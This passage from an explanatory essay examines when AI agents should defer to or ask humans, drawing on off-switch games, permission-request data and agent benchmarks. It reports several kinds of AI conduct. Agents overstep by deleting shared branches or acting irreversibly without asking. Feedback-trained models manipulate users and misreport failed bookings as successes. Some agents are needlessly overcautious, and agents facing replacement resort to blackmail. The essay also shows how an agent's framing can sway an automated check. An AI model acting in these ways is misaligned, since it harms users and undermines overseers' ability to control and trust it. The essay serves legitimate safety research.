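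Cross and colleagues prove that when people consider no outcome perfect, any test that tolerates even one misjudged outcome can pass an AI that will bring about the worst one. Such a test can give more protection when people consider many outcomes perfect. Suppose there are 1,024 settings and people give 100 of them the highest possible value. An AI certain to choose the worst setting, the crash, would have to overvalue the crash and undervalue all 100 perfect settings. That makes 101 errors, so a test that tolerates at most 100 would rule it out. An AI that misjudged only the crash could still pass, and might choose it because it rates the crash as highly as the perfect settings.

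The theorem shows that such an AI could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. Thorstad argues that AI systems learn general features of situations. If so, an AI that avoids crashes at one junction will probably avoid them at the next.

Asking about the plan the AI is about to carry out would be more useful than asking about ordinary cases. If the AI had to show the dispatcher its chosen setting and wait, as Nayebi's scheme requires, she might notice that both trains were about to turn. Cross and colleagues also recommend designs that search less aggressively for the best outcome. One is the *quantilizer*, proposed by Jessica Taylor, which chooses at random from a top fraction of its options instead of always taking the best. If the AI chose from the top 1 percent of the 1,048,576 settings, the chance of a crash would fall from certainty to about 1 in 10,500. If a crash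 loses 1,000,000 points, the remaining risk is still an average loss of about 95 points, so showing the dispatcher the plan would be well worth losing 1 point.

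## How much a human answer is worth

Showing the dispatcher the plan prevents the crash only if she looks at it and notices what is wrong. All four positions rely on somebody like her, and the examples so far have assumed how often that person makes mistakes. In the hotel example, an unsure assistant should ask Alice as long as she gives the wrong answer less than about 31 percent of the time. Whether real people do that well depends on what they know, how carefully they read and how the AI asks.

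### Obeying orders or learning from them

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot can carry out each order or do something else. An action's value to her is a weighted sum of its features, and only she knows the weights. Her orders are evidence about the weights, but she sometimes orders something that isn't best for her.

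Suppose Alice tells her assistant which of two hotels to book for each trip. She names the wrong one 20 percent of the time, and each mistake loses her 10 points. An assistant that always obeys loses her 2 points per trip on average, however long it works for her. An assistant that works out her tastes from all her past orders can recognise many of the mistakes and book the other hotel. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. In the long run, its advantage over the obedient robot is larger when the person makes more mistakes, but it learns her preferences more slowly.

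This assumes the robot has the right model of the person. Suppose the assistant thinks Alice cares only about price and distance from the station. The first hotel costs 80 euros and is 1 km away, the second costs 100 and is 2 km away, and the third costs 120 and is 3 km away. Alice orders the second because it is quiet. Whatever weights the assistant gives to price and distance, the second hotel scores exactly halfway between the other two, so it can't be the single best choice. The assistant concludes that she made a mistake and books a different one.

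In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out features that mattered to the person obeyed less than they should have, and some served the person worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the one that always obeyed. An extra feature gives the robot another way to make sense of an order that looks odd, so Milli and colleagues advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

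They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders, but for each one it calculates what it would have done if that order were its only evidence. A good enough model can easily explain a single order, so a robot with one should nearly always have made the same choice. If its choices often differ from the orders, it probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. The test improved the results of robots with missing features and didn't harm the others. It would detect the problem in the assistant that ignores noise if Alice often chose hotels like the second one, but it can't reveal a missing feature that never comes up in the first ten orders.

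Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but for now should err on the side of obedience. Their model makes disobedience look safer than it often is, because each round is separate from the next. The assistant spoils only one trip if it wrongly overrides Alice, but an AI that wrongly overrides her refusal of a drastic act does damage that it can't repair, whatever it learns later.

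### When the AI knows something the person doesn't

A person who never makes mistakes may still lack information that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has obtained code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The AI knows whether the code is legacy (written for version 1.0) or modern (written for version 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

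| | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the AI always asks, but can only ask whether to run the code. If the user has version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she says no. If she has version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she says yes. Always asking is therefore worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 point.

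The AI does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code then gains 3 points or loses 1, and modern code gains 5 points if the user has version 2.0 and nothing otherwise, for an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best plan, the AI doesn't ask the user half the time, even though it wants exactly what she wants and she makes no mistakes.

The problem goes away if the AI can send her one word saying whether the code is legacy or modern. She can then refuse both bad combinations, and always asking is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2 points. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI loses nothing by always deferring if it can pass on everything it has observed.

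Partial communication can have the opposite effect. In another of their games, the AI may find itself in any of three situations. If it can send no messages, it always asks. If it has a separate message for each situation, it also always asks. But if it has only two messages, it can do best by using them for the two rare situations and acting on its own in the common one, so it may ask in as few as 2 percent of cases. (The published payoffs actually leave a tie between this plan and one that always asks, but a slightly higher payoff in one case breaks the tie.)

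Giving the user more information can also reduce how often the AI asks. In a variant of the file example, the AI asks a user who knows only the first digit of her version number about both types of code. Once she knows the full number, the AI's best plan is to ask about only one type, and the average result rises from 1 point to 1.33. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who draws no conclusions from the fact that the AI is asking. In one case, telling her more lowers the average result from 0.5 points to 0.33, so an AI trying to help her would have a reason to keep her less informed.

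Within these games, skipping the question is good for the user. It becomes dangerous if the payoffs leave out something she cares about, which Garber and colleagues think is likely with any simple payoff function. They also assume that asking carries no penalty and that the game lasts one round. They don't claim that such cases are common in practice.

Nayebi avoids these effects by ranking deference above the task, so his AI waits for permission regardless of what it or the human knows. If the AI in the file example could only ask whether to run the code, this would lower the average from 1.75 points to 1. But Nayebi's AI can also send messages and has to be truthful, so it could say which type of code it has and reach 2 points.

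### What people do with permission requests

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93 percent of these requests and tended to stop paying close attention over time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97 percent.

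If 97 percent of commands are harmless, someone who reads every request will approve 97 percent of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

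In the hotel example, booking without asking was worth 10 points, and asking an Alice who never errs was worth 18. Suppose she still approves every hotel she would like, but stops the bad ones only as often as the testers stopped dangerous commands.

| Share of bad bookings Alice stops | Value of asking | Gain over booking without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.0 | 8.0 |
| 17% (testers early in a session) | 11.4 | 1.4 |
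| 13.6% (all testers) | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| 5% (testers after 50 or more requests) | 10.4 | 0.4 |

If she loses 1 point for each question, asking is barely worthwhile at the start of a session and wastes her time by the end.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own projects. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check. But its users' settings suggest that they find the requests tiresome too. By June 2026, 62 percent of users had switched off permission requests at some point or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with the requests off.

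Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. The testers approved clearly dangerous commands, so designers can't count on that assumption. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows a person's mistakes to depend on the stakes in any way. But it leaves out how many requests a person has already answered, which the testers' results depended on.

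People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with its agents. According to CFA UK's summary, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in more than 40 percent, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that the increase in interruptions was small. Experienced users seem to be moving from checking each step to watching for trouble, which works only if they can still stop the agent in time.

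### What a yes covers

Even a careful yes may cover less than the AI assumes. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user asked an agent to cancel a job, and it picked the one with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's.

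Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the check let 17 percent of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change to a program hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the program's shared history. Paying closer attention wouldn't help the user here, because nobody had asked her about the dangerous step.

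### Learning to get good ratings

People also give an AI system answers when they rate its replies. Developers have an incentive to train on these ratings because users supply them for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training might do. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to produce replies that earned a thumbs-up and avoid ones that earned a thumbs-down. Other language models simulated the users.

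| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful urge | support for the urge | encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see this | not mentioning the error | claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | the user trying it and enjoying it | play down the risks |
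| A user asks a political question | agreement | agree even with extreme views |

Williams and colleagues then changed the first setting so that most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement instead, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else good advice.

An example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve of good advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone good advice gets 98 thumbs-ups, and giving everyone encouragement gets 2. A model that can tell the users apart can give each what they approve of and get 100. A developer who watched only the average rating would see a small improvement.

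The usual tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the manipulative models. Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training and using other models to filter out harmful conversations. Both helped in some settings but sometimes led the model to manipulate users more subtly.

Armstrong's theory of rigging concerns an agent that foresees how its actions will change the answers. The models here didn't need to foresee anything, because training reinforced whatever had earned good ratings. But Williams and colleagues had another model write descriptions that implied which users were gullible, and this may be harder to detect in real users. They also admit that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic.

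A milder version of the problem reached users in 2025. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people too much. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and it thought this and other changes had weakened the part of the signal that limited flattery.

An AI's account of its actions can also influence whoever approves them. When Anthropic built its automated check in 2026, it tried giving the check the agent's explanations and tool outputs, but the check then did worse at catching agents that overstepped. Anthropic suspects that the agent's framing affected the decisions, though the longer text may also have been harder to read. Anthropic now gives the check only the user's messages and the agent's actions.

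### When the question shapes the preference

Wording affects people's answers even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Only 22 percent of another group chose it when told that 400 people would die under it, although the outcomes were the same.

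If the two groups were alike, at least half the participants would have answered differently under the other wording. If nobody would have switched in the opposite direction, then 22 of every 100 people prefer the first programme under both wordings, 28 prefer the gamble under both, and 50 change their choice with the wording. If someone chooses the first programme after reading that it saves 200 people, the chance that she would also choose it under the other wording is only 22/72, or about 31 percent.

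The 50 who go along with the wording may have had no preference before they heard the question. Alice could be in the same position if her assistant asks whether it may read her messages to plan her trips, and she has never thought about it. If she says yes, the assistant can act on that decision. But her answer is weak evidence of what she wanted beforehand, or of what she would say next week if the assistant described the same arrangement as surveillance. So the assistant should not conclude that she cares little about privacy and start reading her medical records.

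The value-of-information formula doesn't account for this because it assumes her preference exists before the question. An assistant relying on the formula would count her yes as a discovery even if its own wording had produced it. London and Mohseni's model does let her work out what she wants, but only through reflection that has no predictable direction. An assistant that words the question can push her in whichever direction it chooses.

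How much harm comes from an answer swayed by the question's wording depends on what the AI will do with the answer. If Alice has no settled preference between two similar hotels, a choice swayed by the wording does her little harm. Before a drastic act, the AI could describe the act to her in opposite ways and go ahead only if she approved both times. This would screen out many answers that depend on the wording, though she might repeat her first answer just to be consistent.

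### Getting better answers

One remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an automated check in March 2026 so the agent could work without constantly asking the user, and the company made it the default for most paying users in August. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the rest. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

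According to Anthropic, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89 percent. The testers refused only 6 that the check would have allowed, so together they would have stopped 943, or just under 90 percent. Human review added almost nothing in this test, although Anthropic still recommends it for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

Asking less often wouldn't by itself make people careful, since the testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. It may help to ask about more than a single command at a time. When Claude Code shows users a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39 percent of the time. This suggests that they read plans more closely, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

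A question can also show what will happen if the person says yes. In the file example, telling the user which type of code she was approving raised the value of always asking from 1 point to 2. Similarly, before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Anthropic's automated check now gets information about what work would be lost. A person would probably find it easier to answer if she saw a list of the files she was about to lose than if she saw only the command. The list should come from the computer rather than from the agent's description, since the booking model learned to report failed bookings as successes.

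Several people could review the same request, with any one of them able to stop it. If each independently catches 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, three people catch 1 − 0.864³, or about 36 percent, and ten catch about 77 percent. Even ten people would catch less than the automated check does, and people who overlook the same misleading detail won't make independent mistakes. Adding reviewers may also make it harder for an AI to control the outcome by influencing a few people. Clark argues that an AI whose goal is the welfare of a whole population would count harm to a handful of overseers as a very small loss, so the number of people who can overrule it matters.

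Finally, people could change their answers later. Williams and colleagues point out that users often rate a reply before its harm becomes clear. Someone whose assistant claims to have booked her flight may give it a thumbs-up, then find out at the airport that she has no ticket. If training used the rating she would give at the airport, it would no longer reward lying about the booking. Later ratings help less when the AI has changed what the person wants. Someone who took up smoking after a chatbot played down the risks may still be enjoying it a month later and give the chatbot another thumbs-up.

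## Do present AI systems know when to ask?

If an AI has a probability for each thing a person might want, it can use the value-of-information rule to decide when to ask. Most language models have no such probabilities, because their developers usually train them on a single score that combines many people's judgments.

### One score for everybody

Typically, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which reply they will choose. The reward model gives each reply a score. If replies $A$ and $B$ have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is

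$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(r_B - r_A)}.$$

The developers then train the language model to produce replies with high scores.

The formula gives the probability that a rater will choose $A$, which is weak evidence of what a particular user wants. Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy up a folder. One reply deletes the old files, the other sorts them, and 60 percent of raters prefer the first. The reward model then scores deleting about 0.4 points higher. It could be that six people in ten badly want the files gone and the other four would be horrified, or that nobody minds much and everyone leans slightly towards deleting. The assistant should ask in the first case and proceed without asking in the second, but the scores are the same, and training on them favours deleting in both.

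A language model can detect that a request is ambiguous and point this out. But it has no list of possible preferences with their probabilities, so developers can't read off its uncertainty directly. Dong and colleagues instead have the model estimate these probabilities on request.

Another way to recover some uncertainty is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Paul Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games. They showed people the pairs of video clips their reward models disagreed on most and asked which clip was better. They called this way of choosing questions a crude approximation, found that it made results worse on some tasks, and wrote that it would be better to choose questions by the expected value of information.

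Disagreement among reward models reveals only the errors they don't share. If five reward models each score 10 percent of replies wrongly, and their errors are independent, all five give the wrong score to the same reply about once in 100,000 cases. But if they all learned from raters who liked long answers, they may all be wrong about the same 10 percent. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models made it harder for a language model to exploit their errors but didn't stop it from doing so, because the reward models made similar mistakes. Agreement among reward models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

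Robotics researchers have represented uncertainty more explicitly. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) describes a method that infers probabilities over reward functions from a small number of human comparisons, in minutes rather than the days earlier methods would have taken. Brown's robots ask for help in states where they expect to generalise badly. Some recent training of language models moves away from explicit uncertainty. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model grades its own replies during training. The grade is again a single number, and there is no second judge that could disagree with it.

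### How often agents ask

Models differ greatly in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models, each in 100 sessions of office tasks with incomplete instructions, set in a simulated company. The models had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 percent of the way through and Claude's 50 percent, by which time an agent may already have acted on a guess.

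In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of incomplete instructions lead agents to ask. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory, and wrote six incomplete versions of each, with the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version in four *harnesses*, the programs that supply a model with context and carry out its actions. The table shows the versions with missing information.

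| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Estimate for both if someone had answered the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody replied to the agents in this study, so Huang and colleagues estimated the last column by replacing the result of every run that contained a question with the same agent's average result when it had complete instructions. The improvement can't be larger than the share of runs with a question, so agents must have asked in at least 24 percent of the runs with a missing goal. The corresponding estimates for compliance imply that they asked in at most about 10 percent of the runs with missing constraints.

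An agent with no goal can hardly overlook the gap, because it doesn't know what to do next, but an agent that is missing a constraint can finish the job without any sign that something is wrong. The zero in the table is partly because the study marks agents against restrictions that nobody told them about, and a careful person might not have asked about all of them either. But missing constraints, like the forgotten thesis in the project folder, are the kind of gap that matters most for safety.

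When the context was unclear, agents tended to search instead of asking. They used about 67,000 more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than the usual 107,000 with complete instructions.

Whether an agent asked depended more on the harness than on the model. In the NullClaw harness, agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three harnesses. General ability didn't help much with incomplete instructions. The two GPT-5.6 models did best of the five models with complete instructions and worst with incomplete ones, and adjusting for their unanswered questions didn't change the order.

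### Whether agents ask more when more is at stake

An agent should be more willing to ask when a mistake would be worse. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether programming agents do this.

They wrote 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a program, and gave each one 32 wordings. The wordings varied in how clearly the user stated the action, how precisely she named its object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems where nobody could undo it. The right action was the same for every wording. Depending on the agent and model, 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs changed something they shouldn't have or did more than the task required. (The paper gives this range once as a share of all runs and once as a share of the runs in which the agent acted.)

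Vague references such as "the old one" often led agents to act on the wrong object. Signs that a mistake would be far-reaching and permanent hardly made them less likely to act. Ji and colleagues switched off step-by-step confirmation, which an agent might reasonably take as a hint not to stop. But people also use these agents with that setting, and an agent that ignores the stakes will ask too little before drastic actions, too much before trivial ones, or both.

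Data from real use look somewhat better. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35 percent of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 13 percent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11 percent were to get approval before acting. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

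These figures don't show how often Claude Code should have asked and didn't, but the interruptions give a rough indication. In 32 percent of them, users stepped in to provide missing technical context or corrections, and a question would presumably have made some of those interruptions unnecessary.

### Failing to notice and going ahead anyway

An agent that doesn't ask may have overlooked a gap in the information it was given, or it may have noticed the gap and carried on. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. In each of 300 programming and database tasks, annotators removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information. In one task, the agent had to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without being told how short a quick stop is. Agents could question a simulated person, who answered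 only questions about one of the gaps. An agent had to resolve every gap to pass.

Most gaps came to light only once the agent had started work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11 percent when it had just the task description. Here are the database results for all four models, each with three attempts per task:

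| Model | Passed with all the information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions aimed at a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the programming tasks, no model passed much more than a tenth when it had to ask.

A model can ask about most of the gaps and still fall from 91 to 39 percent, because finding all four gaps in a task is hard. If an agent finds each gap 61 percent of the time, independently of the others, it finds all four only 14 percent of the time. With three independent attempts, its chance of finding all four at least once is about 36 percent. Real requests may have fewer or less serious gaps, so agents probably fail less often in ordinary use than these pass rates suggest. The last column may also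 be unfair to the models, because a sensible question counted as irrelevant if it was about something the annotators hadn't planted.

Trinh and colleagues also had a language model classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly acted on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing, and their failures hardly changed when they gained a way to ask. By contrast, in 45 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's failures that concerned alignment with the user's request, the model acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

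The two failures need different remedies. A model that acts on a wrong belief resembles, on a small scale, the confident AI that Yudkowsky and Carey warn about. Making it easier to ask questions won't help, because the model isn't uncertain. A model that detects it is stuck but still submits an answer has the information it needs to make a better decision, so a rule or a different reward might be enough.

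After an AI system notices a gap and asks about it, it still has to use the answer. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats detecting a gap, asking a well-aimed question and using the answer as separate steps. In its tests, when models interacted with the user about an incomplete programming task, they performed up to 74 percent better than when they worked alone.

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well newer models handle the last two steps. They built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000, and told the agents to question a simulated client before programming. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 tasks without any client contact, 49 after asking questions, and 75 when given the full requirements at the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5, 39 and 71 in the same three conditions. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models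 after asking, completed 67.

So even agents told to ask recovered only half to two thirds of what they had lost because of the missing information. They also misunderstood some of the replies. When Li and colleagues later questioned the models about requirements that were initially hidden but that the client had since fully explained, the models got between 2.8 and 6.4 percent of them wrong.

### Being sure of facts and being sure of wishes

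Calibration on factual questions is fairly easy to measure. Researchers ask a model many questions, record its confidence in each answer, and compare that confidence with how often it is right. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format.

That result doesn't carry over to what a user wants. A model can rightly be 99 percent sure what a delete command does without knowing whether the user wants to run it. A guess about what she wants can also be checked only against her own preferences, and she may not have formed any if she has never thought about the matter. The studies by Trinh, Huang and their colleagues record whether agents asked, but not how probable the agents thought each reading of the request was, so they are only indirect evidence about calibration.

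Designers can set a threshold for asking without trusting the model's stated confidence, as long as they can test the model on cases with known answers. Allen Ren and colleagues did this in 2023 with a robot system called KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. A language model lists possible actions and gives each one a confidence. The robot keeps every action whose confidence reaches the threshold. It acts if exactly one remains and asks otherwise.

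To set the threshold, the designers collect requests for which they know the right action. Suppose they have 99 of these and want the robot's shortlist to include the right action at least 90 percent of the time. They record the model's confidence in the right action for each request and use the tenth lowest of the 99 figures as the threshold. If that figure is 0.2, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of 0.2 or more. It asks for help if the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal one 0.3, but not if it gives them 0.85 and 0.1. The model's figures don't have to be accurate probabilities. If they are poor, the threshold falls, the shortlists get longer, and the robot asks more often.

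The guarantee holds if new requests come from the same source as the 99 test requests, and if people choose correctly when the robot asks. It also applies only to the average over all requests. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 requests are routine and 100 could do permanent damage. Shortlists that include the right action in 99 percent of the routine cases and 10 percent of the dangerous ones include it 901 times out of 1,000, which meets the 90 percent target. The mentor theorems, by contrast, limit the total chance of catastrophe.

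Demanding a much higher success rate helps only if the designers have enough test cases, and a one-in-a-million error rate would require at least 999,999. With fewer, the method keeps every action on the list, so the robot asks every time. Always asking may be right for drastic acts, but the decision to ask then no longer depends on the model's confidence. A fixed target also doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be, which was Dong and colleagues' objection to confidence thresholds.

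### Rewarding useful questions

Training should help if models ask badly because nobody trained them to ask well. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, on 120 of their tasks. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that identified a gap in the task and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also earned points equal to the fraction of the gaps it had found.

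These numbers amount to a rule about when to ask. In a task with four gaps, a successful question earns 0.3 points at once and 0.25 at the end. If the chance of success is $p$, asking pays when

$$0.55p > 0.1(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 15 percent. The penalty for irrelevant questions matters because a model could otherwise find every gap by asking about everything. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies questions about programming tasks, also warns that surplus questions waste the user's effort and clutter the model's context with information it can't use.

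After training, the model found more of the gaps, asked fewer pointless questions and passed more of the 30 test tasks in each field. Training only on database tasks also improved performance on programming tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve by itself. This gives some support to the view that an AI can learn to recognise unfamiliar cases, though 30 tasks per field is a small test.

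The reward has two weaknesses as a safety measure. The 15 percent threshold is the same whether a wrong guess would spoil a report or wipe a database. The method also relies on a list of gaps that annotators planted, so it can't reward a question about something they overlooked.

### Stopping the agent from outside

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that agents go ahead without enough information because almost everything in their development rewards it. Human raters prefer confident replies that complete the task. Most benchmarks count completed tasks, and companies judge their products in a similar way. Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of guessing the right employee record. If a benchmark gives 1 point for a completed task and 0 for anything else, guessing scores 0.3 points on average, while stopping to ask earns 0 because there is no user to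 answer. If a wrong guess lost 1 point, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the agent should stop. *Designing for Doubt* mentions one group of benchmarks for web agents that gave a score of zero both to an agent that stopped and to an agent that leaked the user's credit card.

Their proposal is *informed abstention*. The agent pauses before a particular action, names what is missing, and takes a definite step to obtain it. There are three reasons to pause:

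- Required information is missing, as when a manager says "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much. The agent asks for exactly those details.
- The agent can't confirm something it is relying on, such as whether an earlier step worked. It makes one limited check and hands over to a person if that fails.
- The action is a serious commitment that nobody has specifically approved. The agent states what it is about to do and asks for approval.

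Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want software outside the model to enforce these pauses, because a model may misjudge which actions are sensitive and a hostile message can make it ignore its instructions. They tested a version of this in 144 simulated scenarios. The agent needed to pause in 120 of them, and in the other 24 the user had already supplied everything it needed. The table compares agents with no pausing policy, agents with written instructions to pause, and agents with the outside check.

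| Model | Hazardous actions blocked, of 120 (no policy / instructions / outside check) | Authorised actions carried out, of 24 (no policy / instructions / outside check) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 / 100 / 108 | 19 / 1 / 22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82 / 93 / 108 | 17 / 19 / 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74 / 91 / 108 | 7 / 2 / 19 |

Written instructions made GPT-4o nearly useless because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. Claude Opus 4.6 was too cautious even without instructions, although in HiL-Bench it tended to submit answers when stuck. Whether a model asks too much or too little evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

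The outside check did better on both counts, but there were only 24 authorised scenarios, so each one moves the result by about 4 percentage points. One part of the check makes sure that every required field has a value, which an agent can satisfy by guessing which Sarah the manager means. Another part uses a second language model to decide whether the user has approved the action, the judgment that Anthropic's automated check most often got wrong. Somebody also has to decide in advance which actions count as serious commitments. The check can catch an agent that knows it is stuck and carries on, but it is much less likely to catch a gap that both the agent and the check's designers missed.

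### What developers tell their models

Developers also write down when they want their models to ask. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Because waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, Anthropic suggests that Claude find a way to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It also asks Claude to take special care with destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

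The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec give similar advice. A model should weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the time and trouble of asking. When little is at stake, it may state its assumption and carry on. When it works unsupervised, it should lean towards caution and limit irreversible harm from misunderstandings. The Model Spec puts more weight on agreeing on a task's limits beforehand, including which side effects are acceptable, while the constitution leaves more to Claude's judgment during the task.

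Both documents express the idea behind the value of information in ordinary language, and both treat irreversible acts as a reason to ask more readily. Neither specifies how sure a model has to be to act without asking. Agents also don't seem to follow the advice reliably. The threat of permanent damage had little effect on the agents that Ji and colleagues tested, which included Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

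Training on such a text can change behavior well beyond the cases a model trains on. Zhang and colleagues adapted Claude's constitution and a related document into a specification for Qwen 3.6-27B. The model wrote practice dilemmas from the specification, then trained on its best answers to them. The dilemmas were single questions in a chat, but the model also behaved better in longer tests where it acted as an agent. In one set of tests, an email agent that is about to be replaced can use blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die. The rate of such behavior fell from 79.1 to 3.8 percent after training.

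A version of the specification that covered only safety reduced misbehavior most, but the model's score on harmless tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8. A version that only listed the titles of the principles worked less well than one that explained them. In a variant that used reinforcement learning, a model rewarded only for general agreement with the specification became slightly more willing to carry out harmful requests than it was before training. The model improved when the reward also included detailed criteria for each dilemma.

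None of the tests measured whether the model asks when it is unsure what someone wants. A model can learn to refuse to blackmail someone, which is plainly wrong, without learning to ask which folder a user means. The practice dilemmas came in pairs that differed in one important fact, such as whether the agent had authorisation, so a model could learn from them to check for permission before it acts. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether theirs had learned this.
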